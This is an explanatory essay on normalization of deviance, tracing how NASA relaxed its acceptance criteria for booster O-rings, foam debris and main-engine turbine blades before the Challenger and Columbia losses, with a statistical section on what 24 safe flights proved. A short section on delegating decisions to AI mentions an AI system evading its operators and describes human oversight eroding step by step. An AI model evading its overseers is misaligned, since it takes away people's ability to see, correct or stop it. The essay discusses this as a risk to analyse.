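# Normalization of deviance and drifting acceptance criteria in oversight organizations

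## Acceptance criteria, oversight bodies and the two Shuttle accidents

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA launched the Space Shuttle *Challenger* with a flaw its engineers had known about for years.

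Before both Shuttle accidents, competent people who mostly followed their own procedures approved conditions that the same organization had earlier ruled out. Nobody at NASA or its contractor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that when tests and flights showed that it did, both organizations raised the amount of damage they called "acceptable". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a similar history for insulating foam. NASA's specification ruled out debris from the Shuttle's fuel tank, yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Engineers said that if they had known this in advance, they "would have had a difficult time clearing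 Columbia for flight". NASA flew the Shuttle another 112 times, and the tank shed foam on most of those flights.

### A crack in a bridge

Suppose a road authority inspects a steel bridge once a year. Its manual tells the inspector to close the bridge to lorries if a crack in any main weld is longer than 5 millimetres. That limit is an acceptance criterion: the stated condition a system must meet before an organization lets it operate. One year the inspector finds a crack of 3 millimetres. The bridge passes, but the designers expected no cracks in that weld at all, so the crack is an anomaly, an observed result that the design or the rules did not expect. (An anomaly can sit comfortably inside the limit, which is one reason people find it easy to leave alone.)

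A year later the crack measures 7 millimetres. The town needs its lorries, so a senior engineer signs a waiver, a formal decision to proceed although the bridge does not meet a requirement. The waiver lets lorries cross for another twelve months. If the weld then splits and the neighbouring girders happen to take the load, the authority has had a near miss, an event that came close to serious harm but did not cause it.

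How serious a new result seems depends a good deal on the reference point the inspector compares it with, though the steel is in the same state whichever one they choose. If the crack has reached 8 millimetres, it is 3 millimetres over the manual's limit, but only 1 millimetre longer than last year and shorter than a 9-millimetre crack that a similar bridge once carried without trouble.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced NASA's official terms for much of this. An "In-Flight Anomaly" was a problem that a particular NASA organization had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. A result was "out of family" if it lay outside the expected range or if NASA had never experienced it before. It was "in family" if NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood it. The program could count even out-of-limits performance as in-family if it had seen such performance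 before and specifically approved it. The rules therefore allowed a manager to measure a new result against earlier flights instead of against the specification.

### What "deviance" means here

Vaughan uses "deviance" to mean a departure from the organization's own standard, such as a design requirement or an engineering prediction. The word suggests wrongdoing in ordinary English, but a departure in Vaughan's sense need not break a rule or feel wrong to anyone inside the organization.

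Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she arrived at this after her first hypothesis proved wrong. She took up the *Challenger* case as an example of organizational misconduct, since the Presidential Commission's report seemed to describe managers who had knowingly broken internal rules to keep to a schedule. She compared the three most controversial alleged violations with what NASA's procedures required and, in the thirteenth month of the project, found that the actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She dropped her hypothesis and set about reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, drawing on an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She concluded that the case was one of "mistake, not misconduct". When her book came out, she told an interviewer (Davies, 1996, *Risk in the rules*) that behaviour which looks deviant from outside can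 become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, wrote that the agency accepted one anomaly in the seals, then a growing number of them, and eventually regarded flights with damaged seals as "normal and routine".

The Presidential Commission judged the same people more harshly and held that NASA had minimized the joint problems in its briefings and reports to management. Although Vaughan and the Commission disagree about blame, they agree that NASA came to tolerate more damage, which is all the definition of normalization requires. The definition also covers conduct that breaks no rule, such as a manager waiving a requirement through the proper channel. By the Commission's count, the manager of the booster project had waived a launch constraint concerning the seals six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. An auditor who looks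 only for broken rules could find little to report in such a record.

### Drift and recalibration

Some acceptance criteria deserve to change. The 5-millimetre limit may have been a cautious guess from a time when nobody had tested that steel. If the road authority now loads sample welds until they fail, learns that cracks shorter than 15 millimetres do not grow under lorry traffic, and rewrites the manual to allow 8, it has recalibrated. Recalibration is a change of criterion that new evidence about the hazard justifies. (It can also go the other way, and the tests might have supported a limit of 2.)

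A criterion drifts when it moves through many small decisions, none of which anyone presents as a change of standard. The authority lets a 6-millimetre crack pass because it is close to 5, then 7 because 6 was fine, then 8. The manual may still give the limit as 5. Both authorities end up letting lorries cross an 8-millimetre crack, so finding out which one drifted requires looking at how each came to accept it.

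A year of lorries crossing a cracked bridge does supply some evidence about cracks of that length, but it doesn't explain why the bridge cracked. A useful check is whether the organization can explain why an anomaly occurs and what would make it worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* lists reliance on past success in place of sound engineering among the harmful practices at NASA, and its example of sound engineering is testing to find out why a system was not performing as required.

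### What destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*

The Space Shuttle consisted of a large External Tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, two solid-fuel boosters attached to the tank's sides, and a winged orbiter that carried the crew.

*Challenger* lifted off on 28 January 1986 at 36°F (about 2°C), 15°F colder than any earlier launch. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint had to hold in the burning gas. The joints opened at ignition, by up to 0.029 inches at the main ring, and the rubber had to spring back fast enough to fill the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly. The Presidential Commission found that a ring was five times more responsive at 75°F than at 30°F. Smoke spurted from the lowest of these joints on the right booster within a second of liftoff. A flame appeared there after 59 seconds and had breached the External Tank by 65 seconds, according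 to the Commission's timeline. At 73 seconds the tank gave way, its contents burned almost explosively, and aerodynamic forces broke up the orbiter. All seven people aboard died.

*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam came off the External Tank near one of the struts that held the orbiter and hit the front edge of the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. The impact breached the wing's heat protection. The breach did no harm in orbit, but when the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air got in and melted the wing's aluminium structure from within. The wing failed and the orbiter broke up over Texas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the seven crew members could not have survived the break-up.

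### The Flight Readiness Review and the bodies around it

NASA applied its acceptance criteria through the Flight Readiness Review, which the Presidential Commission described as it stood in 1986. The review had four levels, starting at Level IV, where contractors certified in writing that the parts they were responsible for were ready to fly. They gave these certificates to NASA's Level III project managers, who worked at the space centres responsible for the boosters, the orbiter and other elements. The project managers then certified their own elements to the Level II program manager. The Level I review took place about two weeks before launch, under the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, with the chief engineer, the space centre directors and senior contractor representatives. Forty-eight hours before liftoff, a Mission Management Team took over. It met again one day before launch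 to close any remaining work, review new or continuing anomalies and look at the weather.

NASA held the Level I review for *Challenger* on 15 January 1986, as planned, and certified the Shuttle as ready. The Commission accepted that NASA had followed the review process "in a procedural sense", but found that concerns known at the lower levels had not adequately reached the top.

NASA and its contractors thus operated the Shuttle and wanted it to fly, but they also certified it. Operators often set up an internal safety office to check their work. Its staff know the system well and sit in the meetings, but they share an employer, and usually a budget, with the people they check. NASA's was called Safety and Mission Assurance. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that it had expected this office to be deeply engaged at every level,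 including the Flight Readiness Review. Instead, it found that the Shuttle's safety personnel "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

An outside regulator has legal power over the operator, as a nuclear regulator has over the company that runs a power station. It can refuse a licence, and its staff do not answer to the operator's managers. But it sees the plant less often than an internal safety office does, and it depends on the operator for much of what it knows. Both are oversight organizations because their job is to judge whether others may proceed. Both also have their own acceptance criteria, such as how much evidence to demand before they agree, and those can drift too.

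### Delegating decisions to AI

AI delegation means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people used to carry out or approve. For example, a software company delegates when it lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) deploy code that an engineer used to read first. The rule that an engineer reads every change is an acceptance criterion, much like the 5-millimetre limit, and it can drift in the same way. The company might have engineers read every change at first, then only the large ones, then a sample, and then only what another AI system flags, loosening the rule each time after the previous stage went well.

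Humans lose control of an AI system when they can no longer tell what it is doing, or can no longer correct or stop it in time. This could happen suddenly, if the system evaded its operators, or gradually, through a series of relaxations like the one above, each of which slightly reduces what people can see. Some AI developers have published control thresholds, which are levels of lost control at which they have said they will act.

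An institution can lose control even while all its AI systems still follow instructions. For example, the managers of a benefits office may be able to switch off the software that decides claims whenever they like. But over ten years, the office gradually loses the clerks who know how to decide a claim, because it chooses not to replace those who retire. Meanwhile, the number of claims grows to match what the software can handle. The managers can then no longer switch it off without stopping everyone's payments.

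The best-known statement of this second concern is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that competition will push organizations to replace both with AI even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that kept strict human oversight would fall behind those that gave it up, and the eventual loss of human influence could be irreversible.

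Their argument is about the future, and its premises are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies one premise they share, that AI progress continues without interruption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of gradual loss of control with a more abrupt ending, in which lesser disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That is closer to what happened to *Challenger*, where NASA tolerated damaged seals for years before one failed on a cold morning.

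The comparison with the Shuttle is weaker in one respect. NASA had a written specification, so investigators could later say exactly what it had departed from. An AI developer can write one too. But nobody may well have ever stated how much human involvement is enough in the benefits office, let alone in an economy. If so, there is no criterion for measuring the small steps.

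## How O-ring damage and cracked turbine blades became acceptable

By the end of 1985, the managers responsible for the Shuttle's boosters were reporting flights with burned O-rings as free of anomalies. NASA reached this point by relaxing its limit on acceptable damage several times, usually after engineers had studied the damage and produced data that supported the change.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a five-step cycle that NASA repeatedly went through. First, a test or inspection turns up a sign of potential danger, such as a scorched O-ring. Officials then acknowledge that it could be dangerous, for example by opening a problem report. Third, engineers review the evidence, and fourth, managers formally accept the risk. Finally, the shuttle flies, and workers who take apart the recovered boosters may find another scorched O-ring.

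Nothing is wrong with these steps in themselves, and an organization learning from experience would follow much the same ones. On Vaughan's account, NASA went wrong by comparing new damage at each review with what it had accepted at the last one, so an exception made for one flight became the standard for the next. NASA kept revising its idea of an acceptable joint without recognizing, as an organization, that it had done so.

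The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave a similar account in 2003. It called the first acceptance a turning point because it set a precedent, and it likened NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger deviations. But according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing this account, so it is not independent support for her. The memos, problem reports and review charts from before the accident are better evidence.

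### The joint and its limits

The booster segments met at field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site. A tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and the two O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch (6 to 7 millimetres) thick, sat one behind the other in the gap. The primary ring was supposed to seal the gap, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty in front of the rings kept the burning gas away from them. A nozzle joint, also with two rings, attached the nozzle at the bottom.

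Thiokol expected ignition pressure to push the tongue and groove together and squeeze the O-rings tighter. Under NASA's June 1977 program requirements, most Shuttle subsystems had to withstand one failure and still let the mission end safely.

The table lists the main steps by which these expectations gave way. The measurements come from *An Accident Rooted in History*, the chapter on the joint's history in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

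| Date | What engineers observed | Limit before | What NASA accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1977, pressure test | The joint opened by about 0.052 inches | The joint should close under pressure | A joint that opens, with shims to tighten the fit |
| November 1981, STS-2 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | No hot gas on the rings | More flights, with better handling of the putty |
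| May to December 1982, tests | The secondary ring could lose contact when the joint opened | A working backup seal | A joint with no assured backup, under a waiver |
| February 1984, STS 41-B | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | No erosion | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985, STS 51-C | Gas leaked past primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Erosion of a primary ring that still seals | Some leakage past the primary ring |
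| April 1985, STS 51-B | A nozzle primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary lost 0.032 | At most 0.090 inches, and none on the secondary | More flights, with a waiver for each |

### A joint that opened instead of closing

In September 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the joint's tongue and groove bent apart, a movement engineers came to call joint rotation. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the official history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, both O-rings leaked. Thiokol pointed out that the same rings had gone through 20 pressure cycles and leaked only in the last few. The company concluded that the joint was sound and that careful assembly, with thin metal shims to tighten the fit, would prevent leaks in flight.

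Some engineers at Marshall, which managed the booster project for NASA, drew the opposite conclusion from the test. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tongue. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to his superiors. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" because the opening joint forced the primary ring to seal in a way that violated industry and government practice, and could leave the secondary ring touching nothing. The Commission found no reply to either memo. Ray also took the data to two seal manufacturers in February 1979, and both doubted that an O-ring was the right seal.

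According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall's managers kept the design mainly because Thiokol kept firing complete motors on the ground and none of the joints leaked. The design called for a joint that closed, so the managers had already changed the standard by judging a joint that opened on whether it had leaked yet.

The firings also tested the joint under easier conditions than a launch. Thiokol fired the motors lying on their sides. Before each firing, engineers crawled through the hollow core of the propellant to pack extra putty into any gaps, which nobody did for motors that were going to fly.

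In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the Shuttle before its first flight asked for more full-scale tests, including firings at propellant temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that existing tests and others under way satisfied the intent of the request, and the committee accepted this. In November NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", the category for parts that had a backup but could destroy the vehicle if they failed completely. NASA conceded in the entry for the joint that nobody could verify the backup once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure.

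### The first erosion, and the loss of the backup

On the second Shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into the primary O-ring in a field joint of the right booster, about a fifth of the ring's thickness. Marshall notified NASA headquarters but did not report the damage at the Level I review for STS-3 or give it a number in its problem-tracking system. The Commission found that no level of the STS-3 review had considered it. Engineers blamed a small hole in the putty and planned to refrigerate the putty before assembly to make it easier to pack.

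Vaughan's cycle fits this episode only loosely. Engineers looked for a cause, but nobody submitted a revised limit to the top-level review, so there was hardly any official acceptance, and NASA kept flying. STS-3 and STS-5 then returned with undamaged rings (STS-4's boosters sank), which must have made the putty explanation look right. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls signals like these "mixed", because when a flight without damage followed one with it, engineers believed they had fixed the problem.

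No later flight from which NASA recovered the boosters had deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint. The damage became more common and began to include leaks and harm to secondary rings, but the field-joint rings did not burn a little deeper each year until one failed.

Marshall's managers accepted Ray's argument about the backup in 1982. High-pressure tests of the rings in May and tests of a new lightweight case convinced them that the secondary ring might not seal after the joint had opened. On 17 December they changed the joint's classification from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, a single point of failure. The official list now gave the effect of a leak as loss of "mission, vehicle and crew".

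NASA had recognized a greater hazard on paper. But a joint without a dependable backup did not meet the 1977 requirement, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, and STS-6 flew on 4 April. Two other NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let STS-6 fly, which Weeks denied.

The written case for keeping the joint relied on the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with only one O-ring per joint. The comparison was weaker than it looked, because the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off its ring. Thiokol's joint had only putty in front of the rings, so they had to withstand most of the pressure themselves.

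Most of the people running the program still believed the joint had a working backup seal. Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle program at the time, told the Commission that he had expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Neither the official list nor the waiver included that exception. Some documents still labelled the joint 1R after *Challenger* was lost.

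### A number for acceptable erosion

In February 1984 the tenth flight, STS 41-B, returned with erosion on the primary O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report, and this time reviewers at every level discussed the damage.

Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. On that basis, Marshall recommended flying the next mission, STS 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur. The Level I review agreed on 30 March 1984. *The Challenger Accident* describes this as diluting the original standard of no erosion to "acceptable erosion" with a numerical margin.

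This is probably the clearest case of Vaughan's full cycle in the record, and also the one that looks most like recalibration. Thiokol had real test data on how much damage a ring could survive, but it didn't understand what determined the size of the gas jet or, therefore, how bad the damage could get. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of how workers sealed the joints, with an answer due by the end of May 1984. Thiokol sent a plan that month, but NASA kept launching while it waited for the final answer, which didn't arrive until August 1985.

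Some of the damage came from NASA's leak check. After assembling a joint, workers forced gas into the space between the two rings to see whether they held. The putty could withstand a low pressure by itself and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas shot through them at the primary ring during ignition.

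When the leak check used 50 pounds of pressure, 12% of flights had damage or leakage in the nozzle joints, compared with 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. In the field joints, engineers had found one anomaly in the first nine flights, but after the change to 200 pounds more than half of all flights had one. NASA also switched in 1983 to a putty that was harder to pack and gave less protection, so the pressure may not account for the whole increase. Lawrence Mulloy, who had managed the booster project since November 1982, agreed before the Commission that the check could cause the holes that led to erosion. He and Thiokol kept the high pressure because without it they could not be sure that a ring would seal at all, a decision that depended on erosion being acceptable.

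By the autumn, the earlier flights had become the standard for judging new damage. In a bulletin on STS 41-D, Marshall dismissed heat damage as "typical of O-ring erosion seen on previous flights".

### Gas past the primary ring

STS 51-C, launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, was the coldest launch up to then. Primary rings had eroded in field joints on both boosters, and soot showed that gas had got past them. Heat had also affected a secondary ring for the first time.

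This was a different kind of damage. In most earlier cases of erosion, a jet of gas had burned a ring that was already sealing the gap. On 51-C, gas had flowed around rings that had not yet sealed. Thiokol's seal expert, Roger Boisjoly, described this to the Commission as a race between the ring sealing and the ring eroding, with the rubber disappearing much faster than under a jet. The 1984 calculation of a 0.090-inch maximum did not cover this damage because it assumed that the ring sealed.

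Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". It did not ask for a minimum launch temperature for the rings, on the grounds that Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record. Vaughan calls such a signal "weak" because engineers thought the circumstances too unusual to recur. Thiokol even regarded the heating of the secondary ring as proof that the backup worked.

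The Level I review on 21 February is the clearest example I know of in the record of a standard being carried over from one review to another. Marshall presented a chart that described the leakage as an acceptable risk "because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the STS 41-C review as authority. Marshall was using a decision about rings that had eroded but still sealed to approve leakage past rings that had failed to seal. It was also relying on a redundancy that NASA had officially given up in 1982.

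In June Thiokol measured how well the rubber ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol reported these results to Marshall in August, adding that it had no reason to suspect the primary ring would fail once ignition was over. NASA still did not set a temperature limit for the rings.

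### The launch constraint and its waivers

STS 51-B flew in April 1985, but Thiokol did not take its left nozzle joint apart until 25 June. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but had held. The primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070.

Marshall responded in July with a launch constraint. Under an internal letter of 1980, this meant that an open problem with a critical part blocked launches until engineers had stopped it from recurring, or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy gave the Commission a looser definition, saying that the project had to show at the Flight Readiness Review whether the latest observation was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held.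 By his definition, a manager could argue that the ring would erode only in a way NASA had seen before, instead of having to argue that it wouldn't erode.

The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Marshall had not put one on the field joint too, since its analysis had failed for one joint and so might be wrong for the other. Mulloy replied that engineers had traced the 51-B failure to a leak check at 100 pounds, a pressure at which the putty could hide a bad ring, and that the field joints were already checked at 200. This plausibly explains the nozzle failure, but it doesn't really answer Ride's point, because the higher pressure ensured only that a ring could seal when workers tested it, at rest and before ignition.

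Mulloy defended his six consecutive waivers by saying that engineers had reviewed the problem again before each flight and found it acceptable. He was less sure in an interview two years after his testimony, when he said that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgment, it was treating a destroyed primary O-ring and a damaged secondary one as "an acceptable thing to fly with".

NASA headquarters received a briefing on the full history of the O-ring erosion on 19 August 1985. Marshall and Thiokol called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and wanted faster work on a fix. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, provided every joint passed the 200-pound leak check and met certain assembly requirements. The Commission later judged that the briefing contained enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight.

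After that, the damage began to disappear from the record. STS 61-B, flown in November 1985, came back with eroded primary rings in both nozzle joints, and gas had leaked past one of the rings. Mulloy reported "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters on 11 December. He later explained that NASA by then expected erosion, so it no longer counted as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight. When damage recurs often enough, people take it as a sign that the machine is working as predicted. Vaughan describes such signals as "routine".

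That same month, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although he belonged to a task force that was still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the accident. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that this was a mistake and that the constraint still applied. Because the problem was marked closed, the constraint did not come up as open in the reviews for *Challenger*, and the Commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

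### The "safety factor of three"

A bridge designed to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. NASA officials used the same phrase for the O-rings, and *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, describes their reasoning. Erosion on STS 51-C had gone a third of the way to the centre of a ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut all the way to its centre. Officials inferred that the joint could take three times the damage it had suffered.

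Feynman, who served on the Commission, replied that this was not a safety factor. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A real safety factor allows a structure to withstand unexpected loads and flaws in the material without damage. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so Feynman called erosion "a clue that something was wrong".

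Feynman allowed that engineers can sometimes accept damage they did not plan for once they know how it grows, but he thought this required a full understanding of the cause, which NASA did not have. O-ring erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody could explain why. Erosion a third of the way through a ring on one flight therefore did not rule out erosion all the way through on the next.

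He was equally sceptical of the mathematical model that NASA used to predict erosion. In the model, the depth of erosion depended on the heat reaching the rubber, raised to the power 0.58. This exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore not have been surprising, even without the uncertainty about the holes in the putty. Twice Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inches is 0.180 inches, far more than the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived when NASA adopted that maximum in 1984.

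The size of the margin also depended on which numbers a manager chose to divide. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, according to later tests. He divided this by 0.053, the worst erosion seen in a field joint, and got a factor of about two and a half. Alton Keel of the Commission's staff reminded him that the flight reviews had set a predicted 0.090 against a demonstrated 0.095, which left a margin of about 5%. With the 0.171 inches from the 51-B nozzle, the factor falls to 0.7, which is no margin at all. (That last comparison is a little unfair, because the 51-B ring never sealed and more gas flowed past it as a result. But no one could guarantee that a field-joint ring would seal either.)

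### Cracked blades in the main engines

Feynman suspected that the problem extended beyond the boosters. He wrote that the criteria used in Flight Readiness Reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness", and he looked for the same pattern in the Shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. He thought the engineering was generally of high quality and that the engineers paid close attention to faults.

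The Space Shuttle's main engines were hard to certify. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then the parts, and only then a complete engine. NASA had the shuttle's main engine designed and assembled all at once, so engineers discovered problems with individual parts late, when it was expensive to find their causes. One such problem was cracks in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump.

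NASA seems to have begun with a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used for aircraft. An engine could be certified for a given time only if two sample engines each ran for twice that time without a failure. NASA originally hoped to certify its engines for 10 missions, so each sample would have had to last 20 missions, or 10,000 seconds at about 500 seconds a mission.

Feynman saw a weakness even in this rule, since two long-lived samples prove little if a third fails early. He argued that, in the spirit of the rule, NASA should have run its engines for no more than half the life of the short-lived ones. NASA instead loosened the rule in stages.

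NASA first stopped testing the engine as a unit because mechanics replaced major parts, such as the pumps, so often that few engines kept the same parts for long. Instead, it began to certify a pump if two sample pumps had each run for twice the required time, and it no longer insisted that the required time be as long as 10 missions.

After the blades cracked, NASA limited how long they could run, measured in equivalent seconds at full power. Blades seemed to last about twice as long at 104% of rated power, the usual level in flight, as at the full 109%, so engineers counted each second at 104% as half a second. Feynman noted that nobody had studied the uncertainty this introduced. The earliest cracks had appeared at 1,375 equivalent seconds, and NASA made that the limit for all the blades in that stage of the turbine.

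The new limit of 1,375 equivalent seconds no longer included the factor of two, which would have reduced it to about 690. A mission at 104% power uses up roughly 250 equivalent seconds, so the new limit allowed a set of blades about five flights instead of two.

NASA's defence was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 was stricter than the old rule required. Feynman found three things wrong with this:

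- It relied on a single turbine. Two others that had run for 3,800 seconds or more had 17 cracked blades between them, out of 59 in each.
- NASA had replaced twice the certified time with the certified time itself.
- The limit stood at a point where inspectors had actually found a crack. They had last looked at 1,100 seconds and seen none, so the crack could have formed at any time in between. Some later experiments did produce cracks at 1,150 seconds.

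About two thirds of the blade sets that ran beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks. *Challenger* was due to finish its last flight with an engine very close to the limit.

NASA's final change was to redefine "failure". The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failed blade, but NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. NASA argued that a crack takes time to grow into a fracture, so if inspectors checked every blade before a flight and replaced the cracked ones, any new crack would be too small to break a blade before landing. Cracking then became a maintenance issue rather than a flight safety issue.

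Feynman conceded that this "may in fact be true". Three engines had run for about 3,000 equivalent seconds with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. The FAA was itself considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow, but only where engineers had analysed the growth carefully with known models, stayed within a known range of experience and tested the materials thoroughly. The Shuttle's engines met none of these conditions.

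Engineers changed the shape of the blades, treated their surface and insulated them against sudden heat, and the new blades had not cracked when Feynman wrote his appendix. The cracking did not lead to a disaster, but that does not mean the limit of 1,375 seconds was sound. The case shows that a criterion can drift a long way without causing an accident, and that engineers can keep working hard on a fault while their managers relax the rule about it.

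### How to loosen a criterion without abandoning it

The boosters and the engines had different faults, yet NASA relaxed the criteria for both in much the same ways.

Tests came to apply to pumps instead of whole engines. There was a good practical reason for this, but two long-lived pumps from different engines are weak evidence of how long any one engine will run. With the boosters, Marshall treated the nozzle joint and the field joint as separate problems, so a failed prediction for one led to no constraint on the other.

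The reference point shifted from the design to the last flight or the worst result so far. This may be the hardest change to spot, because nobody has to rewrite a requirement to make it. Every flight with new damage enlarged the "experience base" that Mulloy asked about, so his question, though it sounds demanding, became easier to answer each time.

The safety margin for the blades also shrank, from a factor of two to none, and NASA defended this by redoing the calculation with a better turbine. The O-ring design had not needed a margin, but NASA created one by measuring how much material a ring could lose and still seal.

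Finally, NASA narrowed what it counted as a failure, from a cracked turbine blade to a broken one. Mulloy made a similar distinction for the boosters when he described the trouble as "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem".

Any of these changes can be a legitimate recalibration. The FAA's proposed rule on crack growth would have changed both the margin and the definition of failure, but it would have required evidence about how cracks behave. Without such evidence, redefining failure is especially harmful because it also changes how past results are counted. Once NASA counted only fractures as failures, its engines had a perfect record because cracked blades now counted as successes.

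## What a run of uneventful outcomes proves

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times and brought its crew home every time. According to Feynman, NASA officials often argued that a risk was acceptable because they had flown with it before. The argument has some merit, since a very dangerous machine would probably not have survived 24 flights. We can calculate how dangerous the Shuttle could still have been despite that record.

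### Twenty-four safe flights

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of destroying the Shuttle, and the outcome of one flight has no effect on the next. The probability of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 30%, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about once in 5,000 tries, so anyone who has seen such a run can dismiss that value. Statisticians commonly dismiss any value of p that would produce the observed run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives this test satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which rearranges to

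p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of losing a crew is 11.7% per flight. (Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives a quick approximation, here 12.5%.) NASA's record was therefore compatible with losing a Shuttle crew on about one flight in nine.

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that with special care a rocket might do slightly better than 1 in 100. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, a risk of 1 in 100 for each booster means about 1 in 50 for each flight. Near the end of the Shuttle program, NASA's own analysts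 used three decades of experience to re-estimate the risk of the early flights at roughly 1 in 10.

| Risk of losing the Shuttle on each flight | Where the figure comes from | Probability of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | NASA's later reconstruction | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | Two carefully made boosters at 1 in 100 each | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Managers | 99.98% |

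A run of safe flights was likely under both the engineers' estimate and the managers', so it was only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' estimate only a 56% probability after 24 safe flights. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the managers' favour would have taken about 300 safe flights, but the Shuttle flew only 135 times in total. To lower the 95% upper bound on the risk of loss per flight to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

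A single accident distinguishes between the two estimates much faster than a run of safe flights does. An accident is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000, which far outweighs the slight advantage the managers' estimate had gained from the clean run. After *Challenger*, it would have taken more than 660 further safe flights to bring the two estimates back to equal odds.

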